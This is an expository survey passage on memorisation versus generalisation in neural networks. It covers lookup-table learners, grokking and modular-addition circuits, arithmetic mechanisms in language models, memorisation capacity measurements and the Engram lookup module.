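Chatterjee tested how well a learner that only memorises can do on the handwritten-digit task. Chatterjee used five layers of 1,024 small tables each, followed by one final table, instead of a single table over all 784 pixels, which would be nearly empty. Each small table reads only k bits, picked at random from the pixels or from the outputs of the previous layer, so it has 2ᵏ rows. As in the single table, each row gets its most frequent answer in the training data, or one chosen by coin toss if there is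 a tie or no example. Every table predicts the final answer, and the outputs of each finished layer are the inputs to the next.

Chatterjee's seven three-bit examples show how this works. The input 000 appears three times, with the answers 0, 1 and 1, and 110 appears twice, with the answers 0 and 1. The input 001 appears once, with the answer 1, and 100 appears once, with the answer 0. Table A reads the first and second bits, table B reads the first and third, and table C reads the outputs of A and B. All the coin tosses came up 1.

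| Pattern | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | one 0, three 1s: 1 | one 0, two 1s: 1 | one 0: 0 |
| 01 | empty: coin toss | one 1: 1 | empty: coin toss |
| 10 | one 0: 0 | two 0s, one 1: 0 | one 0, one 1: coin toss |
| 11 | one 0, one 1: coin toss | empty: coin toss | one 0, three 1s: 1 |

The three small tables do as well on the seven examples as one large table, but only three of their twelve rows are empty, compared with four of the large table's eight. The input 010 never occurs in the examples, but table B has three examples that match it in the first and third places, where both digits are 0.

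The small tables also have an inductive bias, which may or may not suit the target. If they are trained on the five rows 000, 001, 010, 100 and 111 of the majority table, tables A and B have no empty rows. Both output 0 for the unseen input 011, and so does table C. This answer no longer depends on a coin toss. It would be correct if the target were AND, but it is wrong for majority.

The result on the digit images depends on k. The second column below shows the 60,000 training images divided by the number of rows in one table.

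| Bits per table (k) | Training images per row | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 234 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

A new image matches no training image as a whole, but small groups of its pixels form patterns that have occurred many times. With k = 8, each row draws on 234 training images on average, so its answer reflects a tendency among them. With k = 16, there are more rows than images, and a row's answer often comes from one image or is chosen at random. Accuracy on the training images also rises with depth. With k = 8, it is 61% for the average table in the first layer and 88% for the average table in the fifth.

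At k = 2, it is hard to call this memorisation, because thousands of images share each row and the tables keep almost nothing specific to any one of them. The tables at k = 12 are better evidence that memorising and generalising can coexist. They can store enough detail to fit 82% of random labels, yet when trained on true labels they classify 90% of the test images correctly. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary networks also fitted random labels and generalised from true ones.

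Random labels were also harder to fit. The tables needed k = 12 to reach the training accuracy that they reached on true labels with k = 4. Other researchers had found that ordinary networks also fit real data more easily than random data. That difference can't rule out that the networks memorise real data, because Chatterjee's tables do nothing but memorise and show the same difference.

It is only partly clear why the tables generalise. The bound based on counting functions allows a gap of 0.34 between training and test accuracy at k = 2, where the actual gap is zero. The bound doubles with every two additional bits, so it is worthless from k = 6 onwards. The tables also did less well on CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to one bit per colour. Their accuracy in distinguishing five of the ten classes from the other five was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a small image-recognition network.

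### Stored examples and a measure of similarity

Nearest-neighbour prediction answers from the most similar stored example. According to Chatterjee, it fits the training images in the digit task exactly and gets 97% of the test images right. So a system can keep a complete copy of its training data and still generalise well.

The copy alone gives no answer for a new input, so generalising depends on the measure of similarity. With only 000 and 111 stored, counting the bits that differ worked for majority and failed for parity. If two inputs instead count as similar when their numbers of 1s are both odd or both even, predictions from the same two rows are correct for parity on all six unseen rows and wrong for majority on all six.

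Storing more examples doesn't always help. If the store also contains 001, 010 and 100, each with the correct majority answer 0, the neighbours that differ from the input 011 in one bit are 001, 010 and 111. Two of them have the answer 0, so a vote among the three gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works for handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size. On the CIFAR-10 task, nearest neighbours reached only 0.63, the same as the layered tables. Two photographs of a frog may have few pixels in common. Learned measures of similarity do rate such photographs as similar, and Chatterjee counts these measures among the most interesting results of deep learning. If a trained network matches new inputs to old examples, as in the more careful version of the storage view, it must still have learned which inputs belong together.

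### One network for a rule and its exceptions

English verbs follow a rule with exceptions. The past tense of "jump" is "jumped", but that of "go" is "went", which a speaker simply has to remember. Nothing prevents a network from doing both. Suppose that the majority decides in every case except 101, where the answer is 0. With s again standing for the number of yes votes, this network gives all eight answers:

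f = max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2) − max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − 1)

The first two terms are the vote-counting network, whose ten parameters encode the rule. The third is the indicator unit for 101, which encodes the exception in five more.

It is harder to tell whether a learner can find such a combination from examples. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study a version simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule, which gives 1 if a hidden weighted sum of those numbers is positive and −1 otherwise. The remaining fraction ε of the examples are "facts", labelled by coin toss. The learner isn't told which examples are which, and has to apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the facts it saw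 in training.

The facts are indistinguishable from labelling errors during learning. The scoring differs, because most research on noisy labels measures only how well a learner recovers the rule and treats the stored errors as harmless at best.

A learner that can only compute one weighted sum cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts. If it finds the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule. Penalising large weights helps it learn the rule but hurts its recall of the facts, and no strength of penalty makes both errors low.

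Kernel methods can do much better. They resemble nearest-neighbour prediction, except that every training example contributes to every answer:

f(x) = w₁·K(x, x₁) + … + wₙ·K(x, xₙ)

Here K measures the similarity between two inputs, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ. A simple choice is K = aρ + bρ², where ρ is about 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. If each input consists of 10,000 numbers, ρ for two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01 in size. The two terms are then about 0.01a and 0.0001b in size, compared with about a and b when a training input is compared with itself. The squared term therefore has little effect on new inputs but a large effect on the training inputs, so the network can use it to memorise the facts and use the first term to learn the rule.

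The balance between the terms matters. If b is too large, the learner stores the rule's examples one by one as well and extracts the rule poorly. If b is too small, the best setting for the rule involves a penalty on large weights, and the learner loses some facts. For training with squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the exact balance:

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This gives 0.94 when a tenth of the examples are facts and 5.3 when half are. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and has the lowest error on new inputs that any kernel of this type can reach with squared error. When a tenth of the examples are facts and there are about two rule examples for each number in the input, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method, which need not remember the facts.

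The gap widens with more data. Once there are many examples, quadrupling their number halves the error of the kernel methods but divides the best possible error by four. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reduce its error at the faster rate and still recall the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* relates the answer for one simplified transformer to how well that model can keep the facts separate from the rule.

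Farné and colleagues also tried the double task on photographs from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs had their true labels, while 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars labelled at random as cat or dog. In both trained and untrained networks, they froze everything except the final weighted sum, then refitted that sum with penalties of different strengths. In an untrained network, the version that best distinguished new cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. In a trained network with four layers, the best version got every car label right.

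This is good evidence that trained layers can ease the conflict, though the experiment doesn't show how training achieves that, or whether depth is the cause. The cars may also have made the task easier than the mathematical version, because a car looks different from a cat or a dog, whereas nothing about an input in that version marks it as a fact.

### Rare cases

In the rules-and-facts model, recalling the facts is part of the task. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorising can be necessary even if the only aim is to do well on new inputs. By Feldman's definition, a learner memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to if trained without it.

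The argument starts from data with a long tail, in which many kinds of input are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share. For example, a set of 10,000 photographs in ten classes might include 2,000 that each show a kind of thing that appears only once. If each of these kinds has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of appearing in a new photograph, together they account for 20% of new photographs. A learner that ignores the 2,000 labels has to guess on those photographs and gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 18 percentage points to its error. If a tenth of the 2,000 labels are mistaken, a learner that memorises all of them adds only 2 points to its error.

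Memorising only the correct labels would be better still, but the learner has one example of each kind, and the survey *SoK* (2023) notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Doing well on rare inputs can therefore require an exact fit that includes some errors. The benefit again depends on similarity, because the stored label helps only if the learner recognises the next photograph of the same kind.

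*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, reports that experiments on images and language tasks support the theory. It also warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ran the first language tests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that a learner can combine rare features it has memorised separately.

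### Networks built to fit exactly

Memorising is not enough for generalisation, as the construction with 2n + d parameters showed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) give an even smaller construction in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, and calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to store the classes of a million ImageNet photographs. But in their experiments, wide, shallow networks often generalised better than deep, narrow ones with similar training accuracy.

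Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove theorems about tasks with two classes of inputs separated by at least some minimum distance. If a method only builds networks up to a fixed width, then on some task of this kind every network it builds is right at most 51% of the time, however many training examples the method gets. To avoid this, the width must be at least d, the number of input values. Part of the reason is that a first layer with fewer than d units computes fewer than d weighted sums, so an input can change in some direction without changing any of them.

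Another theorem shows that almost every such task has networks that fit n examples with roughly √n parameters, about the fewest possible in general, and that some of these networks generalise badly. However, for each task, some fixed number of parameters is enough to fit training sets of any size, because new examples eventually fall close to old ones with the same label. A network with no more parameters than this must generalise if it fits enough examples, roughly the square of the number of parameters.

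Yu and colleagues also prove that no fast method can find these compact networks unless P = NP. They give a fast method that generalises if there are enough examples, but its networks need on the order of n²d parameters, which is about 2.8 trillion for the MNIST training images. The theorems cover constructed networks as well as trained ones, so they describe what an exact fit can guarantee by itself and don't account for any tendency of ordinary training to produce networks that generalise.

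### How much trained models store

By the counting bound, storing arbitrary classes for a million ImageNet photographs in 0.7 million parameters takes at least 14 bits per parameter. Trained language models seem to store far less. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by compression, counting a text as memorised to the extent that the model shortens its encoding by more than general knowledge of such texts would. A model's output alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have calculated the answer.

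Random data remove this difficulty, because there is nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives every correct token in a sequence a probability of one half, encoding the sequence takes only 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640. The researchers added up the stored bits over the whole training set and repeated the measurement with larger sets until the total stopped growing.

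The most a model could store was nearly proportional to its number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the space in a parameter is not used for this kind of storage.

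The paper received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, call the figure of 3.6 bits a "bold claim", and it varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that learned random labels. Earlier work on invented facts found about 2 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). All such measurements are lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which trained small sets of extra parameters added to finished models, some of the largest datasets gave a reading of zero because training stopped before the encoding of any sequence fell below 704 bits.

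Real text contains patterns that a model can learn instead of storing each passage. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from web pages, the models memorised more as the training set grew, up to about their capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation declined and predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use the same parameters for what many passages have in common. On this account, a network can both memorise and generalise, but the two compete for its capacity.

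Today's language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store one bit for every 520 tokens. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the model could store only one bit for every 52 tokens.

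A model with limited capacity can still store some passages word for word. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on large ones completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so an exact completion no longer showed that a model had stored the passage. But the researchers had removed all duplicates from the training data, and a model is far more likely to store a passage that occurs hundreds of times.

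## Whether trained networks look answers up or compute them

Correct outputs alone don't show whether a network looked them up or computed them, so researchers have looked inside trained networks and altered parts of them to find out. The clearest results come from small networks trained on one task, because researchers can check every row of the table for them.

### Late generalisation

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of twelve. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. Each of the two inputs is a whole number from 0 to 112, so the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows.

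In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on this task. The answers in the full table amount to about 87,000 bits. The network has about 227,000 parameters and, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, could store about nine times that much, so its size doesn't rule out lookup.

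An earlier training result had already suggested that such networks can switch methods. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for operations on two inputs. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks saw no digits. In the most extreme case, they trained a network on half the rows of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training rows right in under 1,000 steps, but its answers on unseen rows improved little until about step 100,000 and were nearly all right only close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

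The delay before a network generalises depends on how much of the table it is trained on. With large training sets, accuracy on training rows and unseen rows rose more or less together. Near the smallest share that still allowed generalisation, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. On some tables, the networks learned the training rows but did not generalise within the allotted training time. This happened for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when the training data covered 95% of the table.

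### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,830 rows, and tested the network on all the remaining 8,939. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the unseen rows right. They then worked out its method from the parameters:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network records the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
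2. Add the two angles by combining the coordinates:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)
   The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A clock with four hours is small enough to check by hand. The hours 0, 1, 2 and 3 sit at the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For 3 + 2, the first coordinate of the result is 0·(−1) − (−1)·0 = 0 and the second is (−1)·(−1) + 0·0 = 1. The scores for the answers 0 to 3 are 0, 1, 0 and −1. The highest score belongs to 1, which is correct because 3 + 2 = 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

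On a clock with 113 hours, one frequency would separate the answers poorly. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network instead used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The network gets the unseen rows right because the identities in step 2 hold for every pair of numbers. Once it has placed all 113 numbers on its circles, it needs no separate information about each pair.

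Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. They measured its loss, which is close to 0 when the network is confident and right, and 4.73 when it gives all 113 answers the same probability. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for most of the activity. Replacing these units' activity with the formula left the accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output scores cut the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it sharply. Blocking the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the hidden units to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

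They also applied these tests at earlier stages of training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network fitted its training rows without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over on the training rows, though accuracy on unseen rows hardly changed. That accuracy improved suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. The network therefore gave the same right answers on its training rows by two different methods at different stages of training.

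Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, seems to drive the change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes two competing circuits, or groups of parts that work together to produce an answer, one of which memorises while the other generalises. The generalising circuit takes over because it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds a theory of how long the transition takes. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised late without weight decay or a similar restraint. Power and colleagues trained the division network without weight decay, but they used small random batches, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

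### One algorithm or several

Some networks do add the angles, as above, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that very similar networks often take the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead. The paper calls the first method the "Clock" and the second the "Pizza". It also found that modest changes to a network's width or its use of attention can switch it from one method to the other.

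On the four-hour clock, the midpoint for 3 and 2 is (−½, −½), and for 0 and 1 it is (½, ½). Both pairs add up to 1, and both midpoints lie on the same diagonal through the centre. The pairs 0 and 3, and 1 and 2, add up to 3, and their midpoints lie on the other diagonal. So the diagonal indicates the sum. The method fails for opposite points, because the midpoint is the centre for both 0 and 2 and 1 and 3, although their sums differ. On a clock with 113 hours, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for them. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

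McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods use the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each hidden unit can still respond to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Units with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is where the sets overlap.

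McCracken and colleagues found this structure in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. For a 113-hour clock, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the right answer's score. Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one therefore depends on how detailed the description is, but neither is a table of 12,769 answers.

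Work in 2026 examined how the structure develops. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks whose training data contained so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. Their parameters still contained most of the relations between angles that addition requires. Idealised networks built from those relations reached 95.8%. That accuracy is partly due to the researchers, who supplied the idealised form, but no test of the original networks' outputs would have revealed their partial method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds pictures of numbers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier work has not fully explained why training produces circles.

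### A two-digit sum in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and their circuits are much harder to isolate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's hidden layers. The second network has 30 million "features", units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features contributed to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping those features in the original model.

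Researchers found that the network adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates another for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate is off by three, but numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five off would select the same answer.

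A complete table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 rows. The last-digit path needs at most 100, like the table in Levesque's Book B. Lindsey and colleagues call this path's features a "lookup table". So the model looks up the last digit and computes with it.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The circuit for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The explanation matched what people write about addition, so it is poor evidence of how the model computed the sum.

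The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. A model that had only stored the text "36 + 59 = 95" would not be expected to use the same feature here.

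Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly process in four other language models. They studied problems such as 226 − 68, which the models answered in one step, without written working. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, about 200 hidden units in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a given arithmetic operation.

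Most of these units follow a simple rule. One is active in subtraction when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. Suppose one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results below 160. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one such rule, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

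They tested this by switching off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. When the researchers instead switched off 25 units per layer, chosen by the rules that applied to each problem, accuracy fell close to zero.

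The rules also explain some mistakes. On problems the model got wrong, the matching units' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right, though there were no fewer of them. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, the partial rules were already the main mechanism at the first stage where the model was good at arithmetic. They then developed gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues saw no switch from memorising to a general method like the one in the modular-addition network.

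*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a rival account in which the computation is more orderly. It reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines position on a line with position on several circles, and proposes that the models add by a version of the Clock method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add using such periodic patterns. The model uses the same mechanism for calendar questions. For example, to find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February (Goodfire, *a geometric calculator*).

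The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 applies a partial rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it can be described as a wave. The accounts mainly differ on whether the waves make up most of the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, changing the model's answers through the periodic features required an intervention at ten times the normal strength, which suggests that other parts also contribute.

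### Circuits found on a sample of inputs

Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using 100 problems per operation that the model had answered correctly, and tested it on another 100 such problems. The circuit may not explain what the model does on other problems.

The vote-counting network with an extra indicator unit for the exception 101 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a researcher tests it only on the other seven rows. Removing the vote-counting units ruins the answers, and removing the indicator unit changes nothing. Every test supports the conclusion that the network decides by majority, which is wrong for 101. Nanda and colleagues could rule out such exceptions for addition modulo 113 by running the network on all 12,769 rows, but nobody can test a language model on every possible input.

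Arithmetic in language models is a realistic example. The models write a number from left to right, so they need to know about a carry before they write the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the models it tested look only one digit ahead. This is usually enough for adding two numbers. In 345 + 456, however, the tens add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 7 or 8 depends on the ones, two digits away. The models failed when a carry came from further away like this, and did worse when adding more than two numbers. A researcher who tested only easy sums could mistake this shortcut for ordinary addition.

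Similar patterns inside two models don't prove that the models work alike. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can represent numbers in much the same way and still differ fundamentally in the structure they learned. Altering part of a model gives stronger evidence than finding a pattern in it, because it shows whether the part affects the answer on the inputs tested. How far the result applies to other inputs depends on how varied the tested inputs were.

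### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to examine which training documents influence a model's answers. If the model retrieves an answer, the documents that contain it should have the most influence. If the model applies a method, documents that demonstrate the method should have influence, and the same ones should help with many questions.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, including short calculations like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents of 512 tokens by influence, an estimate of how much the probability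 of the model's response would change if the document had been missing from training. Measuring that change directly would require retraining the model without each document in turn.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A search of other documents in the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 short calculations, but these documents had little influence.

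The influential documents for mathematics instead tended to show how to solve such problems. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, while most factual questions depended on different documents from one another.

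This supports the view that the models apply methods they have learned, at least on tasks that they can already do. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem on which the models scored 80% or more. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents that their sample missed, since its 5 million documents are a small part of the training data. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the influential documents were clearly relevant. They had also expected reasoning to draw on a wider spread of documents than factual recall, but for the larger model, influence was somewhat more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts.

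### Layers as memories

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which are ordinary hidden layers, work as memories that store what the model retrieves. In this reading, a unit's input weights are a "key" and its output weights are a "value". The more closely the input matches the key, the more of the value the unit adds to the layer's output.

An indicator unit is the extreme case, because its key matches only one input. In trained language models, Geva and colleagues found keys that match a topic or a short run of words, with values that favour plausible continuations. Many units are active at once, and the layer adds their values together. Nikankin and colleagues note that the partial rules for arithmetic are also memories in this sense, with numerical patterns as keys. Like Chatterjee's small tables, such a layer can give an answer for a combination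 of patterns that never occurred in training.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarises later evidence for this reading. Other researchers identified units linked to particular facts, traced the recall of facts to particular feed-forward layers, and developed methods such as ROME and MEMIT that change a fact by editing the weights without retraining.

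### A language model with an actual table

Cheng and colleagues, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, argue that ordinary language models waste computation imitating lookup. In one earlier analysis, a model took six layers to identify the person called "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their module, Engram, adds a lookup table for such phrases.

Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. It uses several fixed formulas to convert each combination into row numbers in a table, then fetches those rows. There are far more combinations than rows, so different phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to share all of them because each formula assigns rows differently. Each row is a list of numbers adjusted during training, not a finished answer.

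The network computes the rest. It compares the fetched numbers with its current representation of the whole text and calculates a weight between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't suit the context, the weight is close to 0 and the entry has little effect. Otherwise the network adds it to its internal state and continues through the remaining layers. In the main experiment, Engram operated at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model.

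To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both were mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and run only a few for each token. In one model, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts. Both models used the same training data and the same amount of computation per token.

| Test | Without the table | With the table |
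|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The table helped with reasoning at least as much as with facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing layers for other work. The internal state after layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state after about layer 12 of the model without it. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

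Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their previous level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided, fell only to 81–93%. The rest of the network had never trained without the table, so the sudden change may have caused part of the drop. The researchers therefore drew conclusions only from these two kinds of task, not from reasoning tests, where the effects were harder to separate.

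Cheng and colleagues divided the parameters that are idle for any given token between the table and the experts. At two smaller model sizes, predictions were best when the table got 20–25% of these parameters. When its share reached about 60%, the advantage over a model with no table had disappeared, because too few experts were left to do the computing.

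## How far networks generalise beyond their training inputs

Nanda and colleagues chose the training rows for their addition network at random, so each number from 0 to 112 appeared about 34 times in each position. If they had left out every row containing 57, the network would have had no data on where 57 belongs on its circles, because it receives each number as a separate symbol that doesn't indicate that 57 lies between 56 and 58. It would probably have failed on most of the 225 rows that contain 57. Even a network with a general method can fail on some unseen rows, depending on how they relate to the training rows.

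### Three meanings of "among"

A network interpolates when its input lies among the training inputs and extrapolates when its input lies outside them. Researchers use at least three tests to decide which case applies.

One test of whether an input lies beyond the training inputs is whether it falls outside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Another test is the distance to the nearest training input. A third is whether the source of the training data could have produced the input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use "extrapolation" only for inputs that the source could never have produced.

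These tests disagree even on the majority vote. As points in three-dimensional space, the training rows 000, 001, 010, 100 and 111 have a convex hull that excludes the unseen input 011, because 011 is not a weighted average of them. An average whose first coordinate is 0 can only use rows that start with 0. Of those, only 010 has a 1 in second place, so the average would have to be 010 itself. The same reasoning applies to any string of bits, since no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. By the geometric test, a network whose inputs are bits therefore extrapolates on every unseen row.

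The point (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is inside the hull because it equals 0.6 × (1, 1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 0). It isn't a possible vote, and two of the networks that compute majority gave different outputs for it.

| Input | Inside the hull | Distance to nearest training row | Same source as the training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011, missing by chance | no | 1 | yes |
| 011, withheld on purpose | no | 1 | no |
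| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | yes | 0.69 | no |

### New images and the convex hull

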